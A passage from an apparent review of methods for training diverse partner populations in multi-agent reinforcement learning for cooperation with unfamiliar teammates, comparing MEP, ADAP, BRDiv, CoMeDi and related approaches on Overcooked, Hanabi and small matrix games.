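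### Training more often with difficult partners

MEP then trains a cooperator with 15 frozen partners, made up of an early, a middle and the best checkpoint from each of the five agents. To help the cooperator learn to play well with difficult partners too, MEP ranks the partners from 1 (highest score with the cooperator) to 15 (lowest). It chooses each partner with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank.

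The hardest partner therefore appears in 23% of episodes, and the five hardest together in 79%. These may well be the five early checkpoints, since they contribute least to the score. If so, the cooperator would spend most of its training with unskilled partners rather than skilled ones that follow an unusual convention.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. If a person's action probabilities always stay within a fraction ε of those of some training partner, the cooperator's expected score with that person is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ times its lowest score with any training partner, where T is the number of steps. This guarantee is very weak for long episodes. If ε is 1% and T is 400, the guaranteed score is only 1.8% of that lowest score.

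In tests with a model of human play, MEP had a higher average score over five seeds than self-play, population-based training, TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners lowered its scores. TrajeDi and MEP used five training runs and Fictitious Co-Play used ten, all with checkpoints. Fictitious Co-Play originally used 32 runs, so the comparison may understate its performance.

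Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played with only one agent. Averaged over the five kitchens, people scored higher with MEP agents than with TrajeDi or Fictitious Co-Play agents, and about as high as two people playing together. They also scored higher with MEP agents than with agents trained by self-play or population-based training, but the researchers took the scores for those two methods from the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, so differences between the two studies' participants could have affected the result.

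Some MEP agents adapted to people. In Coordination Ring, they carried soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood, while the self-play and population-based agents used only one direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, they loaded onions but also served soup when the person was busy. The entropy bonus may have caused this, but so could training with checkpoints and being paired with difficult partners more often.

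### Rewarding disagreement alone

A training program can also leave out the reward for randomness. ScaPT, Hui and colleagues' method for simulating many partners within one network, is designed to increase the mutual information between a partner's identity and its action. This quantity measures how much knowing which partner is playing helps to predict the action, given what that partner has observed. Two partners that both choose left or right by coin toss score 0, while a pair in which one always goes left and the other always goes right scores log 2.

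When Hui and colleagues removed this term in two-player Hanabi, the probability that different partners chose the same action in the same situation quickly rose to 1. Restoring it kept their choices from becoming identical. Making it ten times stronger did not increase diversity and made the partners worse at playing with copies of themselves. Partners that share most of a network may need such a term more than partners from separate runs, because separate runs start with different random values.

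The researchers also ran MEP with the same network design and tested both methods with 40 agents from other algorithms. In two-player games with five training partners, ScaPT averaged 15.95 and MEP 15.64, with margins of error of about 3 points. In five-player games with five training partners, ScaPT led 11.35 to 8.84. MEP scored higher with two partners, and ScaPT's lead with eight was within the margin of error. Rewarding disagreement alone therefore had a clear advantage in only some of the tests.

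### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

Discriminator methods usually train one network to play several variants. At the start of each episode, the program gives the network a number z that selects the variant. A classifier q predicts z from the resulting behaviour, and the network earns a bonus of log q(z | behaviour). With eight equally likely variants, the bonus is −2.08 if the classifier gives each variant equal probability, and rises to a maximum of 0 if it is certain of the correct one. This idea comes from *Diversity Is All You Need*, a method for teaching a single agent distinct skills without a task reward.

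The bonus is closely related to the one in TrajeDi. With K equally likely variants, log K plus the average bonus is at most the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the variants' behaviours, and equals it when the classifier is ideal. The differences that the bonus rewards therefore depend on the classifier's input. If that input includes where the cooks walk, the bonus can reward different routes as much as different jobs, as TrajeDi can.

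### Household robots

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* introduces Behavior Diversity Play, which applies a discriminator bonus to two simulated robots doing housework. Each robot sees only through its own depth camera. The robots set a table with a bowl and a piece of fruit, tidy away two objects, or put groceries in their places, and they fail if they collide. A network first learns to play eight variants, and a cooperator then trains with them.

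The classifier receives a robot's position and its actions over the last 40 steps. It can use any difference in these, but most of the robot's actions are whole tasks, such as "go to the fridge" or "pick up the apple". A difference in actions is therefore more likely to affect a partner than a difference in a single step in Overcooked. The method also includes a small bonus for randomness within each variant.

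Earlier methods produced little variety in these tasks. The researchers recorded which parts of the tidying task the cooperator did with each training partner. After population play (which the study calls population-based training), the cooperator usually fetched only the first object, which implies that its partners preferred the second. With the new method, it was almost equally likely to do any part. This evidence is indirect, because partners that each chose an object at random could also produce an even split. Teiletche and colleagues report similar results in Overcooked, where Fictitious Co-Play populations, like self-play ones, mostly fetched onions.

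The researchers then tested the cooperators in new apartment layouts with 11 held-out partners. Eight were trained agents and three followed scripts. One scripted partner did nothing, and the other two each moved only one object. The table shows how often the pair succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Set table | Tidy house | Prepare groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play population | 18% | 53% | 56% |
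| Population play | 30% | 57% | 56% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| TrajeDi | 33% | 64% | 54% |
| Behavior Diversity Play | 46% | 67% | 76% |

The study's headline figure of 35% higher success is the average relative gain over population play, or about 15 percentage points. The lead over the best earlier method ranged from 3 points for tidying to 20 for groceries. When paired with trained partners in the tidying task, the new method and TrajeDi were nearly tied, at 74% and 72%.

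The classifier helped only when one network played all the variants. These are the success rates for setting the table:

| How the partners were built | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One network playing every variant | 23% | 46% |
| Separate networks with shared vision | 33% | 33% |
| Fully separate networks | 30% | 27% |

Without a classifier, a single network can ignore z and play every variant the same way. Separate networks already differ by chance, so a classifier may be able to recognise them by small habits without pushing them towards new strategies. The separate networks may also have done worse because they were less skilled. When the training partners were fully separate networks trained with the classifier, the cooperator succeeded with them only 39% of the time, compared with 75% for the full method.

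### Any-Play and labels that reveal the variant

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) trains the partner and the cooperator together. Only the partner receives z. The cooperator predicts z from its observations during the game, and both earn a bonus when the prediction is good.

The first test of this method used a version of the cat/dog game. Player 1 can leave the game, send either of two signals, or give up 5 points to reveal the animal. With four variants, Player 1 learned to use a different action to identify each variant. The signals then gave no information about the animal, so Player 2 learned to guess only when Player 1 revealed it. Ten agents trained separately in this way scored 5 points when paired with each other, the best score available to partners that have not trained together.

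This worked because there were exactly as many variants as actions. With two, three, five or six variants, the agents could still form arbitrary codes, and some pairs of strangers failed. Even with four variants, leaving the game at once earned a full bonus for being recognisable, although it is a poor strategy.

For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen added Any-Play to an existing self-play method with card prediction, using 16 or 64 variants. They tested 128 agents from nine algorithms and ran 2,500 games for each pairing.

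| Training method | Self-play | Other runs of the same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| Card prediction and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Card prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Any-Play gained 1.1 points with other algorithms and lost 1.6 in self-play. The results for Any-Play with card prediction come from only 12 trained agents. The reported margins of error are tiny because those agents played so many games, but they don't show how much the results would differ with a new set of training runs.

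Many of the "other algorithms" were also closely related to Any-Play. Of the 104 agents trained without it, 74 used the same underlying method, SAD, though the off-belief agents did not. Lucas and Allen doubt that this overlap helped Any-Play, because plain SAD agents did worse than agents from two simpler algorithms in the same tests. When they paired the cooperators only with agents from three algorithms not designed for play with strangers, Any-Play still came first, but it scored just 7.4, compared with 5.9 for card prediction alone.

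These scores do not show whether the variants followed different conventions, since a single unusual hint could be enough to identify a variant.

### What else a classifier can pick up

A classifier may also tell strategies apart by differences too small for people to notice. *DGPO* (2022) warns that this can happen when the classifier overfits, meaning that it learns accidental details of its training examples. The paper therefore measures diversity by the agents' positions instead of the classifier's output.

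*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from simulated football. A player far from the ball can choose actions at random without affecting the attack, yet a measure that compares actions would rate this as highly diverse. A classifier that saw those actions could also use them to tell variants apart if each variant had its own idle habits.

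They also counted how many different passing routes each method produced when it trained four policies. SMERL, which builds on *Diversity Is All You Need*, produced an average of 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0 routes in three football scenarios. Repeating ordinary training with different seeds produced 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0. Their method, which rewards policies for reaching states that are far apart, produced about three in each scenario.

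## Why can partners behave differently and still share a strategy?

Bonuses for varied trajectories, actions or states reward differences in partners' behavior, whether or not a teammate would have to respond differently. Sarkar and colleagues suggest using cross-play, in which two pairs swap members, to check whether such differences matter. If the score doesn't change, whatever distinguishes the pairs is probably irrelevant to the task.

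Suppose A₁ is a best response to A₂, meaning that no other policy would score higher with A₂, and B₁ is likewise a best response to B₂. If A₁ scores as well with B₂ as B₁ does, so that J(A₁, B₂) = J(B₁, B₂), then A₁ is a best response to both A₂ and B₂, and the difference between those two partners is superficial in Rahman and colleagues' sense.

As with any cross-play score, brittle agents can fail this swap test even when they share a strategy, and adaptable agents can pass it even when their strategies differ. But unlike measures of behaviour, the test depends on how well the agents score.

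### Sixteen ways to follow one convention

Blind Bandits, the small game that Sarkar and colleagues designed, shows what can go wrong. Two players each make k moves, left (L) or right (R), and neither sees what the other does. The team can earn one of two payoffs, S or G. With three moves each, the rules are as follows:

| Payoff | Player 1's moves | Player 2's moves | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
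| S | L, any, any | any, any, L | 16 |
| G | R, L, L | L, L, R | 1 |
| 0 | everything else | everything else | 47 |

Any player 1 and player 2 who both follow the S convention earn S. If one follows S and the other follows G, they earn nothing. The game therefore has two conventions, but 16 of the 17 successful combinations belong to the same one.

Ordinary learning favours S from the start. Against a partner who moves at random, opening with L earns S/2 on average. Opening with R and then moving at random earns only G/32, because the other five moves must also be right. Player 1 therefore learns to open with L unless G is more than 16 times S.

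A bonus for varied behaviour does little to correct this. The 16 combinations that earn S are all different trajectories, so 16 pairs that each play a different one reach the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence for a population of that size, log 16. If a researcher required every pair to succeed with a different trajectory, the first 16 pairs could use these combinations, and only the seventeenth would have to follow G. With five moves each, the first pair that had to follow G would be the 257th.

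Sarkar and colleagues tested this with ADAP, a method from Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*. ADAP penalises policies for choosing similar actions in the same state. For each pair of policies, the penalty is

exp(−KL(πᵢ(s) ‖ πⱼ(s)))

averaged over states s. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies have the same action probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Identical policies therefore incur a penalty of 1. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.17.

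In the original method, all the policies share one network. Sarkar and colleagues gave each policy its own network because they found that sharing one often left the policies highly compatible. They then trained two policies at a time, using ten random seeds and three moves per player. Both policies almost always ended up following S. A larger penalty sometimes led to G, but it also made training less stable.

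The penalty is slightly lower for a population with both conventions, because two S pairs can make opposite moves at only four of the six steps, while an S pair and the G pair can differ at all six. But a pair that starts with S has to change player 1's first move and player 2's last move together to reach G. If it changes only one, it earns nothing. Varying the other four moves lowers the penalty without reducing what the pair earns.

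A cooperator that trains only with S partners will open with L as player 1 and earn nothing with a partner who follows G. Adding G partners would not fully solve this problem, because the cooperator can't see which convention its partner is following. If a share p of partners follow G, opening with L earns (1 − p)S on average and playing R, L, L earns pG. Unless the cooperator plays several episodes with the same partner, it can only choose the option with the higher average. Blind Bandits is good evidence that a varied population can miss a convention, but it doesn't show how much finding that convention would help with an unfamiliar partner.

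The evidence from Overcooked is harder to interpret. Sarkar and colleagues trained a cooperator with eight ADAP partners and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 2.24 on average, compared with 2.08 for an ordinary self-play agent. The gain could be small because the partners' conventions were redundant or because some partners played poorly. When paired with a copy of itself, the best ADAP partner served nearly five dishes per episode, and the worst served none.

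### Changing how differences add up

Other measures might do better, including some that change how differences are combined across a population. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the average distance between policies can be large even when many of them are near-duplicates. Suppose a population contains two identical copies of one policy and two of another, a distance d away. The average distance over all six pairings is 2d/3, which grows without limit as d increases.

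The paper's alternative puts the similarity of every two policies in a matrix and maximises its determinant. Two identical policies produce two identical rows, which makes the determinant zero however different the other policies are. This discourages exact copies. But if the similarities come from the players' actions, two S pairs that make different moves in Blind Bandits give a positive determinant, even though one partner could play well with both.

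Adjusting γ, the setting that controls how much TrajeDi counts a brief difference, doesn't solve the problem either. Fu and colleagues examined both ends of γ's range with a single agent that crosses a five-by-five grid between opposite corners. Two policies move along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. People would probably consider the two diagonal routes the most alike.

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and edge |
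|---|---|---|
| Share of states with different actions (γ = 0) | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Whole trajectories (γ = 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Distance between visited positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Comparing single actions wrongly scores the diagonal routes as more different from each other than a diagonal policy is from an edge policy. This is because the diagonal routes keep choosing opposite actions, while the diagonal and edge policies disagree only at the first step. Comparing whole trajectories scores both pairs as equally different. Any setting between these two would also produce a tie, because the policies are deterministic.

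### Comparing where agents go

The last row of the table measures how far the positions on one route would have to move to match those on the other. Fu and colleagues recommend distances of this kind because they capture visible differences in behaviour. In their football experiment, they also tried adding actions to one version of their measure, and replacing another version with a comparison of actions alone. The table shows how many passing routes each set of four policies produced:

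| What the bonus compares | Three attackers against one defender | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, first version | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| States and actions | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| States, second version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Actions only | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Measuring diversity by actions did the most harm in the counter-attack and corner scenarios, where the program controls all eleven players on a side, many of them idle. The game also has several actions with the same effect. Each average comes from only three training runs, but the scores for corners fell sharply in both comparisons.

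Measures based on states can mislead too. Fu and colleagues describe four policies from ordinary training that always passed to the same player, and four from their own method that used four different routes. A measure of how widely the players' states were spread gave the first group the higher score, 0.0397 against 0.0378, because shooting from different positions increased the spread more than passing to different players did. They also warn that using distances between states could reward differences in irrelevant features if the state description contains many of them.

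More importantly, the distance between two behaviours doesn't reliably show whether they need different partners. Pairs A and B from the earlier kitchen example visit distant squares but divide the work the same way. Two robots that swerve to opposite sides may end up only a metre apart, yet they need different partners. Fu and colleagues counted passing routes but did not pair players from different policies, so their results don't show how many of those routes required different partners.

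### The MAZE comparison

*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* tested whether the choice of diversity measure affects how well the final agents cooperate. Its method, MAZE, trains a population of agents with a separate population of partners and periodically changes the pairings. The standard version rewards differences in action probabilities in each state. A second version, MAZE-T, uses TrajeDi's trajectory measure instead.

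The researchers tested both versions and TrajeDi itself in four Overcooked kitchens. The agents played with untrained partners, self-play partners, partners that MAZE had trained separately, and a model of human play. The table gives each method's average rank over the 16 combinations of kitchen and partner, and its average score with the human model.

| Method | Differences rewarded | Average rank | Score with human model |
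|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | Trajectories | 2.75 | 51 |
| MAZE-T | Trajectories | 1.69 | 85 |
| MAZE | Actions | 1.56 | 92 |

MAZE scored higher than MAZE-T in nine of the 16 combinations and lower in seven. With the human model, the difference between them was less than one standard deviation in every kitchen. TrajeDi did much worse than MAZE-T although both use the same measure, so the rest of the training procedure mattered more than the measure.

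The bonus still helped in a separate comparison of five versions of MAZE, where it improved the average rank from 3.31 to 2.50 when agents changed partners at random. It made no difference when each agent kept the same partner, with average ranks of 3.94 with the bonus and 3.88 without. An agent evidently has to meet the varied partners to benefit from them.

MAZE and MAZE-T also get variety from an archive of earlier partners. They record how well each archived partner scores with every current agent, and choose new training partners from groups with different patterns of scores. This selection resembles the swap test, because it separates partners by whom they play well with. It also separates skilled partners from unskilled ones. The archive may have supplied much of the useful variety whichever bonus the researchers used, so the two measures might differ more without it.

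### The case for measuring behaviour

Measuring behaviour takes much less computation than testing every combination of partners. The ADAP penalty needs only each policy's action probabilities in the same states, and training can reduce it directly by adjusting the networks. Testing compatibility requires extra games and, in Sarkar and colleagues' implementation, a separate network to estimate the score of each cross-pairing. That adds n² − n networks for n policies, or 56 for a population of eight.

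Low-level variety can also be useful because it exposes a cooperator to more states, and nobody knows in advance which differences will matter. Derek and Isola designed ADAP to help agents cope with changes in their surroundings, and tested it in a world where agents survive by gathering food. During training, food could appear anywhere, so it made little difference which direction an agent preferred to explore.

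Derek and Isola then changed the world and searched for the ADAP variant that did best in it, without retraining the network. They compared it with an ordinary network that received further training:

| Change to the world | Ordinary network after 2,000 episodes | Best ADAP variant after 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wall between agents and food | 40 | 47.5 |
| Food only in a far corner | 60 | 74 |
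| Plentiful food that returns slowly | 55.2 | 158 |

Small habits that hardly affected the original task were decisive in the new worlds. When all the food was in one corner, a preference for that direction became valuable. When food returned slowly, the variant with the longest average lifetime waited until it was nearly starving before it ate.

A cooperator might similarly benefit from partners with habits that don't matter when they play with copies of themselves but could matter to someone else. The comparison is loose because this experiment rewarded each agent for its own survival and changed its surroundings rather than a teammate. The search also took up to 200 episodes, whereas a cooperator has to adapt to a stranger during the first episode.

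### When different actions do mean different strategies

ADAP did separate two conventions in another of Sarkar and colleagues' games, Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spots. On each of two turns, both must move one or two spots left or right. They earn a point if they land on the same spot and lose points if they land apart or step off the line. If they stand on the second and third spots, for instance, they can meet only on the first or the fourth, so they must both go left or both go right.

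The two ADAP policies scored 2.0 and 1.808 with their own copies, out of a maximum of 2, but only 0.392 with each other. The researchers also paired them with two scripted players, one that prefers to meet on the left and one that prefers the right:

| | With left-biased player | With right-biased player |
|---|---|---|
| First ADAP policy | 0.768 | 1.112 |
| Second ADAP policy | 1.048 | 0.176 |

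ADAP's policies leaned towards opposite conventions, even though those conventions weren't specified in advance. The penalty had to be unusually small, because larger ones made training unstable and led to very low scores. The second policy also fell short of a perfect score when paired with its own copy, so mistakes may account for some of the low score when the two policies played together.

The penalty worked better here because the choice between left and right usually decides what the partner should do. This is also true of Hu and colleagues' nine equal levers, where any two partners who pull different levers need different teammates. In such games, a low-level difference in behaviour is also a strategic one. The more actions a player can change without affecting its partner, the less a difference in behaviour indicates a difference in strategy. In Blind Bandits, four of a player's six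 moves are free under the S convention, and in an Overcooked episode, each cook has 400 chances to wait, shuffle or take another route.

Even when a difference in behavior does reflect a difference in strategy, training must be able to reach the alternative convention, and the diversity bonus must not be so large that partners stop playing well. A researcher who already knows which choices matter to a teammate, such as who serves the soup, can limit the measurement to those choices. In an unfamiliar game, the researcher needs evidence about how well different partners play together to find out which choices matter.

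## Can partners be made to differ by making them incompatible?

Researchers can use cross-play to train partners as well as to test them. In cross-play minimisation, a new partner earns reward for playing well with a copy of itself and loses reward for playing well with partners already in the population. A cook gains a lot by swapping the two jobs but little by taking another route around the island, because the existing partners can still work with a cook who takes a different route.

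Making partners incompatible works only if partners that score badly together follow different conventions. Agents can also score badly together by refusing to cooperate, and most later versions of the method try to prevent that.

### Why a low cross-play score should be valuable

Sarkar and colleagues derive the objective from how well a population covers the conventions that a cooperator might meet. Their nearest-neighbour score takes each possible convention π, finds the member of population D that plays best with it, and averages the results:

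S(D) = E[max J(π*, π)], with the maximum over all π* in D

Adding a member can't lower this score, because every convention keeps its old best match. Suppose the new member πₙ is itself a convention that the cooperator might meet, with probability p(πₙ). Until now, the best available score with that convention was its cross-play score with the most compatible existing member. Now the best score is at least J(πₙ, πₙ), so S(D) rises by at least

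p(πₙ) × [J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π*)]

A new partner therefore adds most when it has a high self-play score and a low cross-play score. In the earlier kitchen example, pairs A and B took different routes and pair C swapped the jobs. If the population contains only A, and strangers are equally likely to follow A, B or C, the nearest-neighbour score is (200 + 180 + 0)/3, or 127. Adding B raises it to 133, while adding C instead raises it to 193.

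The formula also includes p(πₙ), the probability of meeting πₙ, which nobody knows in advance and which the training objective leaves out. If strangers like B were more than ten times as common as strangers like C, B would be the better addition. Even a highly incompatible partner adds nothing if no one would ever meet it.

### LIPO, BRDiv and L-BRDiv

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul introduced LIPO in 2023. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, give its objective for policy πⱼ as

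J(πⱼ, πⱼ) − λ max J_XP(πⱼ, πₖ), with the maximum over all other policies πₖ

J_XP is the cross-play score, summed over both ways of assigning the two policies to the two positions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes only the score with the most compatible other partner. LIPO trains all the partners at once, which can make training unstable because each partner's objective changes as the others learn.

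BRDiv, by Rahman and colleagues, trains a separate best response for each partner. If Rⱼ is the best response to partner Pⱼ, the program estimates J(Pᵢ, Rⱼ) for every combination of i and j. It adds up the scores of the matched pairs, then adds the amount by which each matched pair outscores the mismatched pairs that share one of its members. For K partners, the total simplifies to

(2K − 1) × (sum of matched scores) − 2 × (sum of mismatched scores)

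Suppose cook 2 is the partner and cook 1 is the best response. A population of A and B scores 480 (3 × 400 − 2 × 360), while a population of A and C scores 1,200. BRDiv directly checks whether a good response to one partner also works with another, which distinguishes strategic differences from superficial ones. LIPO instead pairs the partners with one another.

Both objectives can still score a population with duplicate strategies above a more diverse one. In their work on minimum coverage sets, Rahman and colleagues describe a grid game in which two agents should meet at one of four corners. LIPO's objective is 36 − 48α for a population that covers all four corners and 40 − 40α for one that covers two corners twice each, where α is the weight on cross-play. The second value is larger for every positive α, so full coverage scores lower whatever the weight. BRDiv also scores the population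 with duplicates higher. The four conventions are distinct but compatible enough that the penalty for including all of them exceeds the penalty for repeating two.

L-BRDiv replaces the fixed weight with a constraint that each matched pair must outscore every related mismatched pair by at least a set margin. A repeated corner violates this constraint, because the best response to one copy does equally well with the other. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as emulating a minimum coverage set.

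| Method | Cross-play that it penalises | Separate best responses |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | With the most compatible other partner | No |
| BRDiv | All mismatched pairs of partner and best response, added together | Yes |
| L-BRDiv | Any mismatched pair that comes within a set margin of a matched pair | Yes |

### How agents cheat with handshakes

A partner can lower its cross-play score without learning a new convention, by recognising when it is not in self-play and then not cooperating. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal that makes this possible a handshake.

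In an example from Overcooked, one cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner has learned to pick the plate up, but any other partner ignores it and keeps fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook does nothing for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a copy of pair A learns this routine. It loses only a few steps at the start and still scores about 200 points in self-play, but it scores nothing with the original pair A. It therefore does as well on the objective as pair C, although it divides the work exactly as pair A does. The routine barely lowers the self-play score because two cooks playing with their own copies never reach most of the kitchen's possible states. Their policy can sabotage a partner in those states without affecting that score.

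Cui and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, where agents deliberately ended the game quickly by playing cards that didn't fit. A cooperator learns little from such a partner, because after a failed handshake nothing the cooperator does will earn points.

### ADVERSITY and mixed-play

Two methods try to stop agents from working out whether they are in self-play or cross-play. An agent that can't tell has to cooperate in both.

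Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, relies on the fact that Hanabi players can't see their own cards. If a player receives a hint that its usual teammate would never give in the current position, it could tell that it is playing with a stranger. But if the player held different cards, the usual teammate might have given the same hint. ADVERSITY trains a model to find hidden cards that would make the observed history plausible in self-play. Training then uses this reinterpreted history, so the player can't treat an odd hint as proof that its teammate is a stranger.

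Overcooked has no hidden cards to reinterpret, and some kitchen states can arise only when strangers play together. Sarkar and colleagues therefore introduced mixed-play, which makes such states part of self-play. Each mixed-play episode has three steps:

1. The program picks a random moment in the episode.
2. Until that moment, the program randomly chooses at every step whether the new policy or an existing one controls each player. It discards this part of the episode.
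3. From that moment on, the new policy controls both players, and the program trains it to score as many points as possible.

The players aren't told when the switch happens. A cook that sees an untouched plate may be about to play the rest of the episode with a copy of itself, and it would then lose points by refusing to cooperate.

Sarkar and colleagues' full method, CoMeDi, trains its first partner by ordinary self-play. It then adds partners one at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. Each new partner πₙ minimises the loss

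L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π*) − βJ_M(πₙ, π*)

where π* is the most compatible earlier partner, J_M is the score from the last part of mixed-play episodes, and α and β are weights. In Blind Bandits, where bonuses for varied actions had kept producing the same convention, the cross-play term alone reliably led to the second one.

Mixed-play relies on players losing points when they repeat a handshake. If they can signal without a penalty, they can identify each other again right after the switch, and an agent can keep sabotaging everyone who fails to respond. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing penalty-free signals from the game or penalizing them.

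### Balance Beam

Sarkar and colleagues tested different amounts of mixed-play in Balance Beam, where two players on a line of five spots try to land on the same spot. The first convention scored a perfect 2.0 with a copy of itself, 1.368 with the right-biased scripted player and 0.384 with the left-biased one. A useful second convention would therefore favor the left.

Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty and never helps the team, so the researchers counted it as a sign of a handshake.

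| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Games with a step off the line | Perfect games with first convention | With left-biased player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the new partner had the lowest cross-play score, but it was also the worst at the game. With a mixed-play weight of 0.25, it no longer stepped off the line but still made poor moves to avoid matching the first convention. At 0.5, it played perfectly with a copy of itself and did best with the left-biased player. At 1, it followed the same course as the first convention in 24% of cross-play games, so the pressure to cooperate had started to outweigh the pressure to differ.

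The best partner in this test did not have the lowest cross-play score. Choosing by the gap between self-play and cross-play scores would have favored the partner trained without mixed-play (a gap of 2.008) over the one trained with a mixed-play weight of 0.5 (a gap of 1.8).

These results come from a tiny game with only 25 possible starting arrangements, so 16% may represent just four of them. The table also doesn't show how much the results vary across training runs. Choosing β was easier than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers already knew which moves were senseless and what the two natural conventions were.

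### The Overcooked study

Sarkar and colleagues then trained cooperators for Overcooked with populations of eight partners and tested them with 25 people recruited online. Each person played two 40-second rounds with every agent. The average scores in Coordination Ring were as follows:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi cooperator | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| Cooperator trained with cross-play minimisation alone | 2.48 |
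| Cooperator trained with ADAP | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over the three other agents was clear (p < 0.001). Its lead over the human expert was less certain (p = 0.045), and the expert played in person with a separate group of eight people.

Cross-play minimisation alone did only slightly better than self-play, so mixed-play evidently accounts for most of the improvement. Mixed-play may have helped by preventing handshakes, but it also produced much more skilful partners. In Coordination Ring, the eight partners trained without mixed-play had self-play scores from 2.75 to 4.56, while CoMeDi's partners, trained with it, scored from 4.92 to 5.99.

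Mixed-play makes agents practise from states that they would not reach by themselves. When Gessler and colleagues varied the starting states in the same kitchen without trying to diversify the partners, scores rose. CoMeDi's cooperator could therefore have done well with people because it learned from more capable partners, because those partners followed more conventions, or both.

The researchers looked for evidence of different conventions by training a classifier to match the cooperator's observations from these games to one of the eight training partners. In Coordination Ring, it matched 2,349 of 5,000 observations with more than 50% confidence. Of these, half matched the first partner, which came from ordinary self-play, a quarter matched the third, and 15% matched the eighth. Three partners were never the most likely match.

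Twenty of the 25 people matched the first partner most often, three matched the eighth, and two matched the third. This supports the idea that people differ, but also suggests that several of the conventions were rare or absent among them. In Cramped Room, by contrast, only 5% of confident matches were with the self-play partner, and nobody matched it most often. Sixteen people were closest to the fifth partner and eight to the second.

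The classifier had to choose among eight options, and its choice may have reflected the cooperator's behaviour, so a match with a convention doesn't prove that the person followed it. The cooperator also had no memory, so it could have switched conventions as the kitchen changed. This may explain why one participant complained that it sometimes broke an established flow.

CoMeDi did not score highest in every simulated test. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 2.94 with a partner trained alongside a model of human play, compared with 4.52 for the self-play agent.

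### Sabotage without a handshake

Hiding the partner's identity doesn't remove every reason for sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a game that lasts a single move:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 point, and swapping partners earns 0. Player 2 never has a reason to choose D, since C scores higher whatever player 1 does. But changing C to D in the first convention lowers its self-play score by only 0.1 points and lowers one of the two cross-play scores from 0 to −1. An objective that weights the two kinds of score equally therefore favours D.

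The players can't use a handshake here, because neither observes anything before moving. Mixed-play can't help, because the game has no earlier part in which to confuse them.

Lauffer and colleagues solve this by requiring every partner to be "rational", meaning that it is a best response to at least one possible teammate. D fails this test. To enforce the requirement, their method gives each partner an extra training teammate called a manipulator. The partner is trained only to score well, mostly with its manipulator. The manipulator learns to steer the partner towards a convention that conflicts with the rest of the population. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

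The results in Cramped Room cast doubt on what low cross-play scores had seemed to show:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play minimisation alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimisation with rational partners | 240 | 240 |

The strategies look completely incompatible in the first two rows because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. Partners that had to be rational were fully compatible. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that ordinary self-play agents from separate runs did almost as well there after switching partners.

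The conclusion may be slightly too strong. Lauffer and colleagues' method also trains the partners with one another for a small part of the time, which makes them more compatible. In the same kitchen, another version of the method found a rational partner that scored only 4.6 with a fixed self-play agent. The self-play agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. These directions clash if neither cook can adapt, but a cook trained with both can handle either, so the difference is superficial by the best-response standard.

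Cross-play minimisation can also remove a partner's ability to adapt. In a game where two agents collect red or green coins and score when their coins match, Lauffer and colleagues' rational partners developed different favourite colours. When two partners with different favourites played together, they saw that they disagreed, picked up a matching coin and still earned some reward. CoMeDi, by contrast, drove the cross-play score to zero. People often adjust when a plan isn't working, so a population of partners that never adjust may not represent them well.

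### ROTATE

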